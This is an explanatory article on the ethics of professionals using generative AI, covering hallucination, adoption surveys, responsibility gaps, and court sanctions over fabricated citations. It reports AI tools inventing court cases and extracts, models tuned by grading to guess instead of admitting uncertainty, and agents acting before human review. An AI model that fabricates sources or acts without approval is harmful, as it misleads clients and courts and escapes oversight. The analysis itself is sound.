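# Ethical concerns about generative AI in professional practice: accountability, fairness and consent to data use

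## What professionals use generative AI for, and what they owe

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large bodies of data and uses them to produce new text, code, images or audio. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, doctors, lawyers, accountants, consultants and software engineers have begun using such software to draft documents and code that other people rely on. A lawyer may use it to draft a contract, an accountant to summarize new tax guidance, and a doctor to write up a consultation. The ethical debate about this practice has three main subjects. Accountability concerns who must explain faulty work and face the consequences. Fairness concerns how the errors, benefits and burdens fall on different people. Consent concerns whether people have agreed to the use of their data in these tools.

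### How the software works, and why it can be wrong

Most tools that write text or code contain a large language model, which is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues, 2026) describes how these models work. Developers cut a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers. The model receives a stretch of text and computes how likely each token is to come next. Training compares this forecast with the actual next token and adjusts the connections to improve the forecast. Developers usually then train the model further on human feedback about its answers. When a user types a request, the model computes a forecast, the software adds one token to the text, and the cycle repeats until the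 answer is complete.

No step in that cycle checks whether a sentence is true. In a legal brief, the words "as the court held in" nearly always precede the name of a case, so the model is likely to continue with something that looks like a case name, whether or not the case exists. Plausible but false content of this kind is called hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces it to two causes. The first is statistical. If nothing in the training text separates true statements of some kind from false ones, a model trained to imitate the text will produce some of each.

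The second cause that Kalai and colleagues give is the way developers grade models, which explains why hallucination persists after further training. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune a model to score well on such tests end up with one that guesses. If the test took off half a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.2 points on average, and "I don't know" would score higher. The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, therefore want the field to change how it scores its existing tests.

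Some errors are harder to spot than an invented case. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists three: a real case cited for a point it does not support, a real case that a higher court has since overturned, and an argument that concedes something the client did not need to. Connecting the model to a database of real court decisions helps with invented cases but does much less for these errors. All of them can appear in competent prose, which readers tend to take as a sign that its writer understood the matter. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) calls this tendency "experience-as-real": people respond to coherent output as if someone had meant it, even when they know that no one did. A false sentence from a language model usually reads as smoothly as the true ones around it, so it lacks the warning that a tired junior's badly written memo gives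 its reader.

A drafting tool returns its text to the person who asked, who decides what to do with it. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and can act along the way, for example by sending, filing or changing things. Developers build one by connecting a model to other software, such as a search engine, an email account or a company's code. The model outputs an instruction, the other software executes it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to compute the next step. Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) gives the example of an agent that researches regulations, drafts a document, finds the problems in it and revises it without step-by-step guidance.

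The ethical difference between drafting tools and agents is when a person can catch a mistake. A lawyer can correct a draft letter before anyone else sees it, but an agent with access to the firm's email may send the letter before the lawyer has read it. One American lawyer who answered the Thomson Reuters survey was happy with "prompting and reviewing a result" but thought that agents went "a step too far" in removing oversight.

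### How many professionals use it, and for what

In that survey of more than 1,500 people in law, tax, accounting, corporate risk and government, 40% reported that their organisation used generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier. Only 15% reported using agents, though another 53% were planning or considering it. Individuals have adopted AI faster than their organisations. According to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026), 74% of 1,816 professionals in 62 countries were using AI tools several times a week in March and April 2026.

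Law shows the same split. The legal software company 8am surveyed about 1,300 legal professionals and found that 69% used general-purpose generative AI for work, up from 31% the year before, while 46% of firms had adopted such tools. The survey ran from September to October 2025, according to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026), so the present share is probably higher. More than half of the respondents worked at firms that offered no AI training and planned none. Among the lawyers in the Thomson Reuters survey who used generative AI, 80% used it for legal research, 74% to review documents and 59% to draft briefs or memos. Agents were still rare in law, with 16% of firms using them, according to Black's *AI in the legal profession* (2026).

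The best figures for medicine come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 American doctors in January and February. It found that 72% had brought at least one AI application into their work. The headline figure of 81% also includes doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%), followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%) and documenting billing codes, charts or visit notes (28%). The last category includes AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note from it, but the association did not count them separately. Its questions also covered all AI, not only generative AI.

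Accountants report heavy use of AI, mostly for modest tasks. In Thomson Reuters' *Actionable insights for tax and audit firm leaders*, 81% of people in tax and audit firms regularly used AI, and 35% used tools that their firm had not authorised. A study commissioned by the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS, 2026) surveyed more than 200 staff at one mid-sized British firm and interviewed 50. At that firm, 53% used generative AI to write emails and edit text, 46% to summarise meetings or documents, and 33% for help with spreadsheets and other software. Nearly three-quarters found that it sped up their tasks, and 72% worried that it could produce errors or wrong decisions.

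Software engineers have gone furthest in using generative AI, especially agents. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports the highest figures, with 90% of more than 15,000 professional developers using coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% using them daily. In April, Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) had reported 59%, from 1,100 respondents who included students and executives. The gap is probably due more to who answered than to three months of growth. Developers also restrict agents fairly tightly. In the April survey, 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to a system, and 63% rarely or never let them run entirely alone. Stack Overflow's larger annual survey, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), found that 67% of respondents who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew, and only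 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems.

These percentages are rough. JetBrains, 8am and Thomson Reuters all sell AI products to the people they surveyed. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, recruits respondents mainly through its own pages, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that this makes frequent visitors more likely to answer. Some of the surveys count any AI, and others count only generative AI. But the trend is the same in all of them, and use is now common enough in all four professions that clients should expect it.

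### What a professional owes, and to whom

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of developers said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and only 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. A developer can often check code by running it, but a doctor's or lawyer's client can seldom check the work so easily. This is a large part of what sets a profession apart from other work.

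Professionals have expert knowledge that takes years to acquire, and the people they serve cannot easily judge whether the service was good. A patient who recovers might have done so without the treatment, and a client who loses a lawsuit may have had an excellent lawyer but a weak case. Economists call such services credence goods, because buyers have to take their quality on trust even after the purchase. In law, medicine and much of accounting, the state or a professional body therefore controls who may practise, and practitioners in return accept stricter duties than ordinary sellers.

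Four of these duties matter most here. Competence means having the knowledge and taking the care that the work requires. Loyalty means putting the client's interests ahead of one's own and other people's. Confidentiality means protecting what the client reveals. Candour means telling the client, and sometimes a court or regulator, the truth about what matters to them. The duties differ in detail between professions. An auditor, for instance, must be independent of the company whose accounts she examines, because investors rely on her report. Software engineers and consultants fit this description loosely, since in most countries anyone may take up either trade, but their clients, like patients, depend on work they cannot inspect.

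Generative AI complicates each duty. A lawyer who cannot explain how a brief reached its conclusion has a competence problem, even if the conclusion is right. An accountant may breach confidentiality simply by pasting a client's ledger into a public chatbot. A firm that saves ten hours with AI has to decide whether loyalty to the client calls for a smaller bill. Candour raises the question of disclosure, which means telling people that AI contributed to the work and is separate from asking their permission. Unauthorised tools make these problems harder to sort out afterwards because, as Thomson Reuters warns tax and audit firms, their use can leave no log of what the tool received, what it produced, or whether anyone checked it.

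Clients and patients have the most direct stake in how professionals use generative AI, but it affects other people too. Third parties, such as a bank that lends on the strength of audited accounts, the opposing side in a lawsuit or the users of a piece of software, rely on professional work without having hired anyone. Colleagues have to work with what the tools produce. A nurse acts on a doctor's note, and a senior engineer reviews code that a junior generated in minutes. The junior may lose the practice through which earlier juniors learned the work. Employers choose the tools, set the pace of work and decide how much time there is for checking. AI companies know the most about how their tools fail, and they write the terms on which professionals use them.

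The people whose data or work trained the tools are the easiest to forget, since most of them never deal with the professional. They include authors, programmers and patients whose records or recorded speech ended up in a training set. Stack Overflow objects, on behalf of the programmers who write its answers, that AI tools still draw on those answers but do not always credit the writers. The company has its own interest in the matter, because it sells access to the answers.

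### An invented case: the signed note

A woman with a strong accent visits her doctor. He says, "A tool helps me take notes," and she nods. The tool is an AI scribe, which transcribes accents like hers less accurately than others. She tells him that she has stopped taking her blood thinner because a hospital doctor told her to after a stomach bleed. The scribe's draft note lists the blood thinner as a current medicine, but the rest of the draft is accurate and well organised. At the end of a long clinic, the doctor skims the note and signs it. A week later, the practice renews the prescription based on the note. She assumes that the doctor heard what she told him and wants her to start again, so she takes the tablets and bleeds badly.

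The case raises three separate questions, so deciding who is at fault does not settle all of them. Changing the facts of the case can change the answer to one question without changing the answers to the others.

The first question is who answers for the harm. The doctor signed the note, but the practice bought the scribe and filled his day with appointments, and the manufacturer sold a tool that worked worse for some patients than for others. Some may argue that none of them had enough control or foresight to deserve blame, which would leave what philosophers call a responsibility gap. The question would remain even if the patient had spoken with the accent the scribe transcribes best and the error had been bad luck. It would also remain if she had read and signed a full explanation of the tool, because by agreeing to be recorded she would not have agreed to let the doctor sign the note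 carelessly.

Even if the doctor had noticed and corrected the mistake, leaving no harm to compensate, the scribe's errors could still burden some patients more than others. If the scribe makes more mistakes with some accents, patients with those accents depend more on their doctors to catch errors at every visit, while all patients may benefit from a doctor who types less. Detecting this pattern requires a comparison across many patients, which neither this woman nor her doctor can make.

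The last question is what she agreed to. The doctor's sentence was true, but it left out that the tool recorded her voice, that software would write the first draft of her medical record, and that an outside company might keep the recording or use it to improve its product. Whether she agreed to any of this by nodding does not depend on how the visit turned out. If the scribe had transcribed every word correctly, she would have gone home safe but still not known that it had recorded her.

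## Whether AI errors leave no one responsible

Some philosophers argue that learning machines can cause harm for which no one is responsible. Whether this can happen when a professional uses generative AI depends partly on what "responsible" means, since the word has at least four meanings.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Blameworthiness means deserving blame for a harm because of a fault such as recklessness or neglect. Answerability means being someone whom others can rightly ask to explain and justify what happened by giving reasons. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) contrasts an answerable person with an eyewitness, who can only report events. Accountability means that a person or body must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a disciplinary panel, that can judge it and impose consequences. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio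 and Mecacci, 2021) takes this definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for a harm or bear a penalty.

The four kinds of responsibility often go together, but each can occur alone. Imagine that an accountant asks a chatbot whether a bakery qualifies for a tax relief and copies the answer into a memo to the owner. The answer is wrong, and the bakery has to repay the relief with a penalty. Suppose the accountant never read the memo and died before anyone noticed the error, by which time the deadline for legal claims had passed. She deserved blame, but no one can ask her for reasons, no panel can judge her, and no one owes the bakery money.

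In another version, she checked the memo against the tax authority's own guidance, which contained the same mistake. She does not deserve blame. The bakery has no legal claim against her, and her professional body does not pursue the matter. But if the owner asks why she gave that advice, she still owes him an answer.

The firm might also have put the wrong accountant's name on the file, so that the professional body summons a colleague who never saw the memo. He is accountable to the panel because he must explain his conduct to people who could punish him, but he has no advice to justify, deserves no blame and owes the bakery nothing. If the insurer of the accountant who wrote the memo has to compensate the bakery, the insurer is liable, though no one would blame it for the advice or ask it to justify what she wrote.

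Even if no one deserves blame for an AI error, someone may still have to explain it, face a regulator or pay for it.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Under most accounts of moral responsibility, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which usually includes the ability to do something else, and could have foreseen it. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), asked whether anyone meets these conditions when a learning machine causes harm.

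When an ordinary machine causes harm, someone is usually responsible. The manufacturer passes control to the operator by writing a manual that tells her what the machine will do. A candle needs no manual because everyone knows how candles work. A man who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

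Learning machines make it harder to assign responsibility for errors. A neural network's behaviour comes from training rather than from code written line by line, and developers have to test the network to find out what it does because they cannot read this off its connections. Some machines also keep learning while people use them. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

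In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about weapons. He imagined an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army of its limits, and they could not predict what it would do after learning from experience. The commanding officer sent it into battle but did not choose the target. Trying the aircraft for a war crime would be pointless, because punishment requires suffering, and the aircraft cannot suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control them fully but are too young to bear full responsibility.

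The shared argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had control over it and could foresee it.
2. For some outputs of learning systems, no human had both control and foresight.
3. The system is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore no one is responsible for some of the harms that learning systems cause.

A responsibility gap arises when an AI system causes harm for which no one is responsible. Matthias thought that society could not do without learning machines and would have to change its moral and legal practice to deal with the gap. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because justice in war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths.

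Neither of them was writing about drafting tools, and the argument only partly applies to these tools. Developers usually fix a language model's connections before releasing it, so it does not change with use as the lift does. But no one can predict from the connections what the model will write, and the same request can produce a correct answer one day and a false one the next.

The claim that the system is not a moral agent is the least disputed part of the argument. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as the majority view, on the ground that AI systems lack freedom and cannot act for reasons. Sparrow argues that docking an advanced robot's wages or destroying it would be punishment only if its suffering moved us as a person's does. A few philosophers think that we could blame a robot that feels nothing. Even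 if they are right, this would change little in professional work, because a senior lawyer whose human assistant invents a case is not excused by the fact that the assistant is also to blame.

### Whether professionals lack control and foresight

The weakest step in the argument that AI errors leave no one responsible, at least for professional work, is the claim that no human has both control and foresight. A professional usually cannot foresee which sentence of an AI draft will be wrong, but she can know that such drafts contain errors, and for most purposes that is enough foresight. Similarly, we blame a driver who speeds past a school and hits a child, even though he did not know which child would run into the road.

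Matthias would object that a statistic is no guarantee. He thinks that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best does not help to settle who is responsible for one that fails. This is plausible if the manufacturer has done everything it could, but much less so if someone knew the risk and ignored it. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, gives the example of an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to reduce the risks, even though she cannot predict its behaviour. She is plainly to blame when it injures bystanders. Königs concludes that responsibility gaps can arise only when the harm is not due to carelessness or malice.

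A professional also has control when it matters most, because an AI draft does nothing until she uses it. Matthias considered whether a human expert could verify a machine's results and take responsibility for them. He rejected the idea in the case of a program that identifies lung cancer cells in microscope images, because the program was meant for places without an expert. If every machine came with an expert to control it, he wrote, nobody would need the machine. But a lawyer or doctor who uses a drafting tool is the expert, and the tool can save her time if she can check a draft faster than she could write it. Matthias's objection is stronger where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, because the expert is then under pressure to skip the check.

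A professional who signs an AI-generated draft also adopts it as her own. Philosophers have asked whether a person can take on responsibility by declaring that she does. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, rejects the idea that a commander can accept blame and punishment in advance, but argues that people can make themselves answerable for what an AI system does, before or after the harm. A lawyer's signature on a brief is a natural example, since the judge can assume that she stands behind every line, including those she did not write.

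But signing does not give a professional control that she did not have. According to Buddeberg, a human reviewer can take responsibility for an AI system's proposals only if she understands them, knows roughly how the system works, can weigh the legal and moral issues, and has enough time to do so. A doctor who signs without reading because the clinic leaves him no time is answerable, but he may deserve only part of the blame. At the extreme he becomes a moral crumple zone, a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

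The reviewer also needs some way to check the facts without the tool. Sparrow describes fighter pilots whose computers interpret the radar data and display each aircraft as a friend or an enemy. The pilot makes the final decision to fire, but he has to trust the display. A lawyer is better placed, because she can look up the cases a chatbot cites. A consultant who receives an AI summary of 10,000 emails is in a position closer to the pilot's, unless she reads a sample of the emails herself.

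These replies leave two kinds of case unresolved. One is an error that no reasonable check would find. A programmer might generate code with AI, read it, test it and ask a colleague to review it, and it might still corrupt a customer's records when two orders arrive at the same instant. She would have taken proper care, and she could not realistically have foreseen the failure.

The other kind involves AI agents that act before anyone has reviewed their actions. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, discuss what other researchers have called a "proxy gap", which opens when an agent acts on a user's behalf with partial autonomy and the user neither fully understands nor fully controls what it does. Usually, though, someone had control earlier, when deciding what the agent could do. Most of the developers in Stack Overflow's April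 survey blocked their agents from making unapproved changes, so the option is well known. A law firm that lets an agent email anyone without approval has been careless and, as Königs's example of the engineer shows, cannot excuse itself by saying the agent was unpredictable. A gap in blame remains only if the firm tested the agent thoroughly and restricted it sensibly, and the agent still sent a confidential draft to the wrong person.

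Mao and colleagues want software teams to look for such gaps before they build. Their method compares the system's planned tasks with each person's role, finds where responsibility and control do not match, and turns those mismatches into written requirements for human oversight. In a trial, experts rated the resulting documents higher than those from a standard method on six of seven quality measures. Most participants were students, so the trial does not show how well the method would work in a company.

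The surviving cases may not be special to AI. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse although no one is culpable, and that we accept this if the engineers took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the comparison assumes what it needs to prove, because engineers know fairly well what reasonable care involves for bridges, while for AI this is still in dispute. Their reply is a good one for now, but as professions settle how much checking is enough, the standard of care for an AI draft should become as familiar as the standard for a bridge.

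### Responsibility without fault

Kiener denies that responsibility always requires control and foresight. His main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who is driving carefully and runs over a child through bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, because he could neither foresee nor prevent the accident. But most people would find it callous if he told the parents that their child's death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him.

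Kiener argues that the driver is answerable even though he did nothing wrong. In Kiener's view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it (the causation clause) and had a duty to guard against harm of that type (the obligation clause). The driver meets both conditions, since everyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting people. Kiener calls this "strict" answerability because it does not require fault. It resembles strict liability in law, under which a person may have to pay or accept punishment however careful she was. But a strictly answerable person only has to give an answer, and she can avoid blame by showing that she took due care.

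To support this, Kiener adapts an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When we fail to do what we have reason to do, that reason still gives us reason to do the next best thing. A mother who cannot take her children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Likewise, the driver's duty to protect pedestrians continues after the child dies. The next best thing he can do is to face the parents, explain what happened and what precautions he took, and assure them that he did not take their child's life lightly. Refusing to do so would insult the grieving parents.

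Other philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment. On this view, the driver has nothing to answer for, because he does not endorse hitting the child and has no reason to drive differently in future. One might also think he owes the parents sympathy rather than an answer. Kiener admits his argument is not a "knockdown" one and offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver.

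The argument is stronger for professionals than for drivers. The parents never entrusted anything to the lorry driver, while the bakery's owner chose his accountant, paid her and relied on her because he could not check her work. If her careful advice turns out wrong, explaining the error is part of the service she sold. She can tell the owner that she used a chatbot, what she checked and why she missed the error. She need not explain how the chatbot's network produced it, which perhaps no one can do.

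If this is right, the first step of the gap argument holds for blame but not for answerability. The argument then supports the weaker conclusion that learning systems cause some harms for which no one deserves blame.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four, partly because a person who owes an explanation may be unable to give a good one. Matthias and Sparrow's argument concerns one of the four, the culpability gap, in which no one deserves blame.

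A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their own decisions to one another. Moral accountability in this sense is nearly the same as answerability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a doctor who uses an AI system to make a diagnosis and cannot explain it to the patient, because neither she nor the system's designers can trace how the system reached it. A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation of an official decision. Case managers used to make many such decisions themselves, but software now makes part of them, which has given much of the discretion to programmers and data analysts. Many of them work for private companies that do not want to disclose how their systems work.

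Active responsibility is the duty to prevent future harm and promote good. A gap in active responsibility arises when people who build or use AI do not realise they have this duty, or lack the training or motivation to fulfil it. One example is a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that limiting their harmful effects is not her job.

For a professional who drafts with generative AI, the gap in explanation should be smaller than for the doctor with the opaque diagnosis. A lawyer can explain why she believed a sentence by pointing to the judgments and statutes she read, even if she cannot explain why the model produced it. If she has no such reasons, she could have found them before she signed. The gap in active responsibility looks more common in practice. 8am's survey found that many law firms offer no AI training, and a lawyer who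 has never heard that chatbots invent cases is less likely to check for them.

*Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the philosophical debate, contains a sensible objection to the fourfold division. The four problems have different causes and need different remedies, so grouping them under one name can mislead. An official who fully explains an AI-assisted decision to a citizen has dealt with public accountability, but the citizen may still have suffered a harm for which no one deserves blame.

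### Whether a gap in blame matters

The remaining part of Matthias's gap is fairly small. It consists of harms that AI errors cause despite proper care, which someone has to answer for but no one deserves blame for. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a problem, or even a gap.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that AI creates a responsibility gap. According to the survey article, he thinks that other writers have concentrated too much on blame, and that other ways of holding people responsible, such as demanding their reasons, can suffice when no one is to blame. The weakness of this view is that one kind of responsibility may not substitute for another. A bakery owner may accept his accountant's explanation of an AI error and still feel that someone should put things right.

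Königs accepts that gaps may exist but thinks they are harmless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's concerns include the usual worry that people who cannot be blamed will take less care. Königs replies that on any plausible account the gap never covers careless people. It remains fair to blame a careless engineer or commander, make her pay and punish her, so her reasons to be careful are as strong as before. He adds that we can sometimes justly require people to pay for damage they caused even if they are not to blame. That would help the bakery's owner, who needs money more than he needs someone to blame.

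Königs's reply is convincing in principle, but it assumes that we can tell careful people from careless ones. This is often difficult with AI-generated work, especially when someone has used an unauthorised tool that left no log. A careless person could then claim that no reasonable check would have found the error. Better records would solve this problem, and professions need them whether or not there is a responsibility gap.

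Huzeyfe Demirtas, who defends a position close to Königs's, argues that a soldier who takes all reasonable precautions before shooting an arrow into a war zone is not responsible if the arrow kills someone, and he thinks a carefully deployed AI system is no different. Champagne quotes this comparison in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025) and replies that, unlike an arrow, which can only go astray, an autonomous machine can do harm when nothing has gone wrong with it. He instead compares such a machine to the cartoon revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who decide for themselves where to fly. A police force that issued such guns could not excuse itself by saying that its officers had aimed carefully.

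Champagne also thinks that Königs contradicts himself by speaking of a responsibility gap that is not a problem, because the word "gap" already implies that something is missing that ought to be there. This is largely a dispute about words. Königs defines a gap as the absence of a responsible person due to the machine's autonomy, and leaves open whether anyone ought to be responsible. He says that if the definition required that someone ought to be, he would claim that there are no gaps.

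Champagne's argument about autonomy is more serious, but it does not apply to the tools that professionals use now. He holds that only "autonomy in its strict free-will-like version" creates responsibility gaps, and says that no one has yet built robots that make their own decisions in this sense. A chatbot that drafts a contract is far from having this kind of autonomy. An agent that sends emails is closer, but its users still decide what it can do and whether it needs approval.

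In a 2022 paper, John Danaher goes further than Königs and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone. A doctor with one intensive care bed and two patients who need it must let one of them down, and the decision may haunt her. If a machine made the choice, no one would have to carry that burden. The idea is worth taking seriously for such cases, although the family of the patient who is refused the bed may want to hear reasons from a person. It has little bearing on ordinary drafting errors, such as an invented court case or a wrong drug in a medical record, because getting the document right would wrong no one.

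In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) doubts that blame is worth protecting. Gogoshin accepts that AI creates situations in which no one is responsible, but argues that they are neither new nor worse than what came before. On this view, practices of blaming are already flawed and often do harm, and we can discourage wrongdoing in other ways. We should worry less about the nature of AI systems and more about the people who build and deploy them, and what those people want from the systems.

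### Too many responsible people

Long before generative AI, political theorists worried about harms to which so many people had contributed that no one could say who was responsible. Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. In a well-known example from 1987, a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly 200 people drowned. The official inquiry found that the company was extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the AI responsibility gap can be reduced either to this older problem or to the problem of how groups can act and bear responsibility.

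Kiener concludes nearly the opposite from the same facts, that AI leaves us with an abundance of responsible people. In one of his examples, an engineer, Carol, writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet roads. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

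Kiener argues that Carol's and Dan's responsibility does not decrease as more people come to share it. If Dan owes the victims an answer, he still owes it when Carol turns out to owe them one too. Someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and the victims may have reason to approach her first, but even someone who contributed little is answerable if she had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

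The obligation clause limits how many people are responsible. Someone who posted a mistaken tax tip on a web forum may have contributed to the chatbot's wrong answer about the bakery, if the post ended up in the training data. But she had no duty to protect the bakery from bad professional advice, so she does not meet Kiener's conditions for answerability. The accountant who gave the advice meets them, and the company that built the chatbot probably does too, if it offered the tool for tax questions.

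When hundreds of people are answerable for a harm, the victim cannot in practice demand an answer from each of them, and singling out a few looks arbitrary and unjust. Kiener calls this a dilemma and suggests that a person can help to resolve it by voluntarily taking responsibility, since it is not unjust to hold her to her own offer.

By signing a document, a professional tells the client whom to ask first about errors in it. She is a reasonable first contact because she accepted the role, is paid for it and knows the document better than anyone else the client deals with. But her signature does not cancel the duties of others, such as the tool's maker and her employer, and she may not know enough to answer for them. Only the maker can explain how it tested the tool, and only the employer can explain why it allowed two minutes for each check. Clients can rarely make either of them reply,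 but regulators and courts often can, so accountability to such bodies matters most when many people are answerable.

### Who answers for the signed note

There is no responsibility gap in the case of the doctor who signed an AI-drafted note listing a blood thinner that his patient had stopped taking. He had heard her say that she had stopped, so he could have checked the draft against his memory. Errors in such drafts are a familiar risk, and the draft became part of her record only when he signed it. He is answerable to her, and blameworthy if a careful doctor in his position would have read the list of medicines before signing. His long clinic may reduce the blame, but he could have checked the list even on a busy day.

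The practice and the manufacturer are also answerable, because both contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against it. The practice must keep its records accurate, and the manufacturer must test its product on the kinds of voices it will record. Whether either is also to blame depends on what it knew and what it did about it. The patient contributed causally by taking the tablets, but she had no duty to guard against errors in the practice's records, so she is not answerable for them.

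The doctor might not be to blame if the facts were different. If he had read every line and the scribe had mistranscribed the dose of a drug recorded only at another hospital, he might have had no reason to notice the error. He would still owe the patient an explanation when it was discovered. If the practice had let an AI agent renew prescriptions from unsigned drafts, he might never have had the chance to correct the note. The patient should then first question whoever decided that the agent could act without him.

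## The professional's duty to check what they sign

When a professional signs an AI draft, the people who rely on it assume she has checked it. Courts and regulators now hold whoever signs or submits a piece of work responsible for it, whichever tool drafted it. Professionals therefore have a duty to verify AI-generated work before relying on it or passing it on.

In December 2025, a California appeal court ordered a Los Angeles lawyer to pay $7,500 for filing a brief with invented quotations and misstated cases. According to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025), the justices held that the lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its content, so they did not need to know whether AI was involved. Other professions have the same rule. *Professional negligence* (2026), by the British law firm Hill Dickinson, cites recent documents that apply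 it to surveyors as well as solicitors.

### Why a signature implies a check

The American federal courts' Rule 11 explicitly ties a lawyer's signature to a duty to check. By signing or filing a document, she certifies that, to the best of her knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. If she signs a brief without reading it, she misleads the court about that inquiry, even if every case in the brief is real.

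A lawyer signed a brief by his New York co-counsel without studying the cases it cited, and the brief contained at least eight invented citations. In January 2026 a judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ordered one of the two lawyers to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and the other to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

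Judges need to trust signatures because they cannot look up everything themselves. In a 2025 English judgment discussed in Solicitors Journal's *Can artificial intelligence be trusted for legal research?*, the High Court wrote that the administration of justice depends on lawyers making only submissions that they can properly support. People outside court also rely on the signer to check carefully so that they don't have to repeat the work. A pharmacist who receives a prescription does not examine the patient again, and a bank that lends on audited accounts does not recount the stock.

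A professional can delegate much of the checking. Few partners read every clause of a 300-page contract before signing a letter about it. But a signer who delegates has to know that someone competent did the work. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a judge sanctioned a supervising lawyer over a brief with a fake citation, which the judge attributed to a lack of care and supervision.

### The leading cases

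In the best-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart hit his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed cases showing that a bankruptcy pauses the deadline. He turned to ChatGPT for the first time, thinking it was a kind of "super search engine", and it produced more cases when he asked for them. Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief in March 2023 after reading it for flow and grammar. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) found that LoDuca had read none of the cited cases and had not asked Schwartz about his research.

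Six of the decisions did not exist. Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find them. Castel could not find them either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca and Schwartz handed over extracts that ChatGPT had written, including one whose legal analysis Castel called "gibberish". Schwartz had already tried and failed to find that decision. Castel found bad faith and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He did not object to AI as such, and compared it with the help that good lawyers get from juniors and databases.

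England's rule comes from the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a trainee barrister signed a pleading that relied on five nonexistent cases. She denied using AI, but the judges concluded that she had either included the fake cases deliberately or used AI and then given untruthful evidence about it, according to 11KBW (2025), a barristers' chambers whose member represented the law centre in the case. In the other, a solicitor relied on research his own client had done with AI tools.

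The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even if somebody else did the research. They compared the duty to that of a lawyer who relies on a trainee's work or on an internet search. They referred the trainee barrister to her regulator again and asked it to look into her supervision too. They warned the heads of law firms and chambers that courts might in future ask what they had done to prevent such errors.

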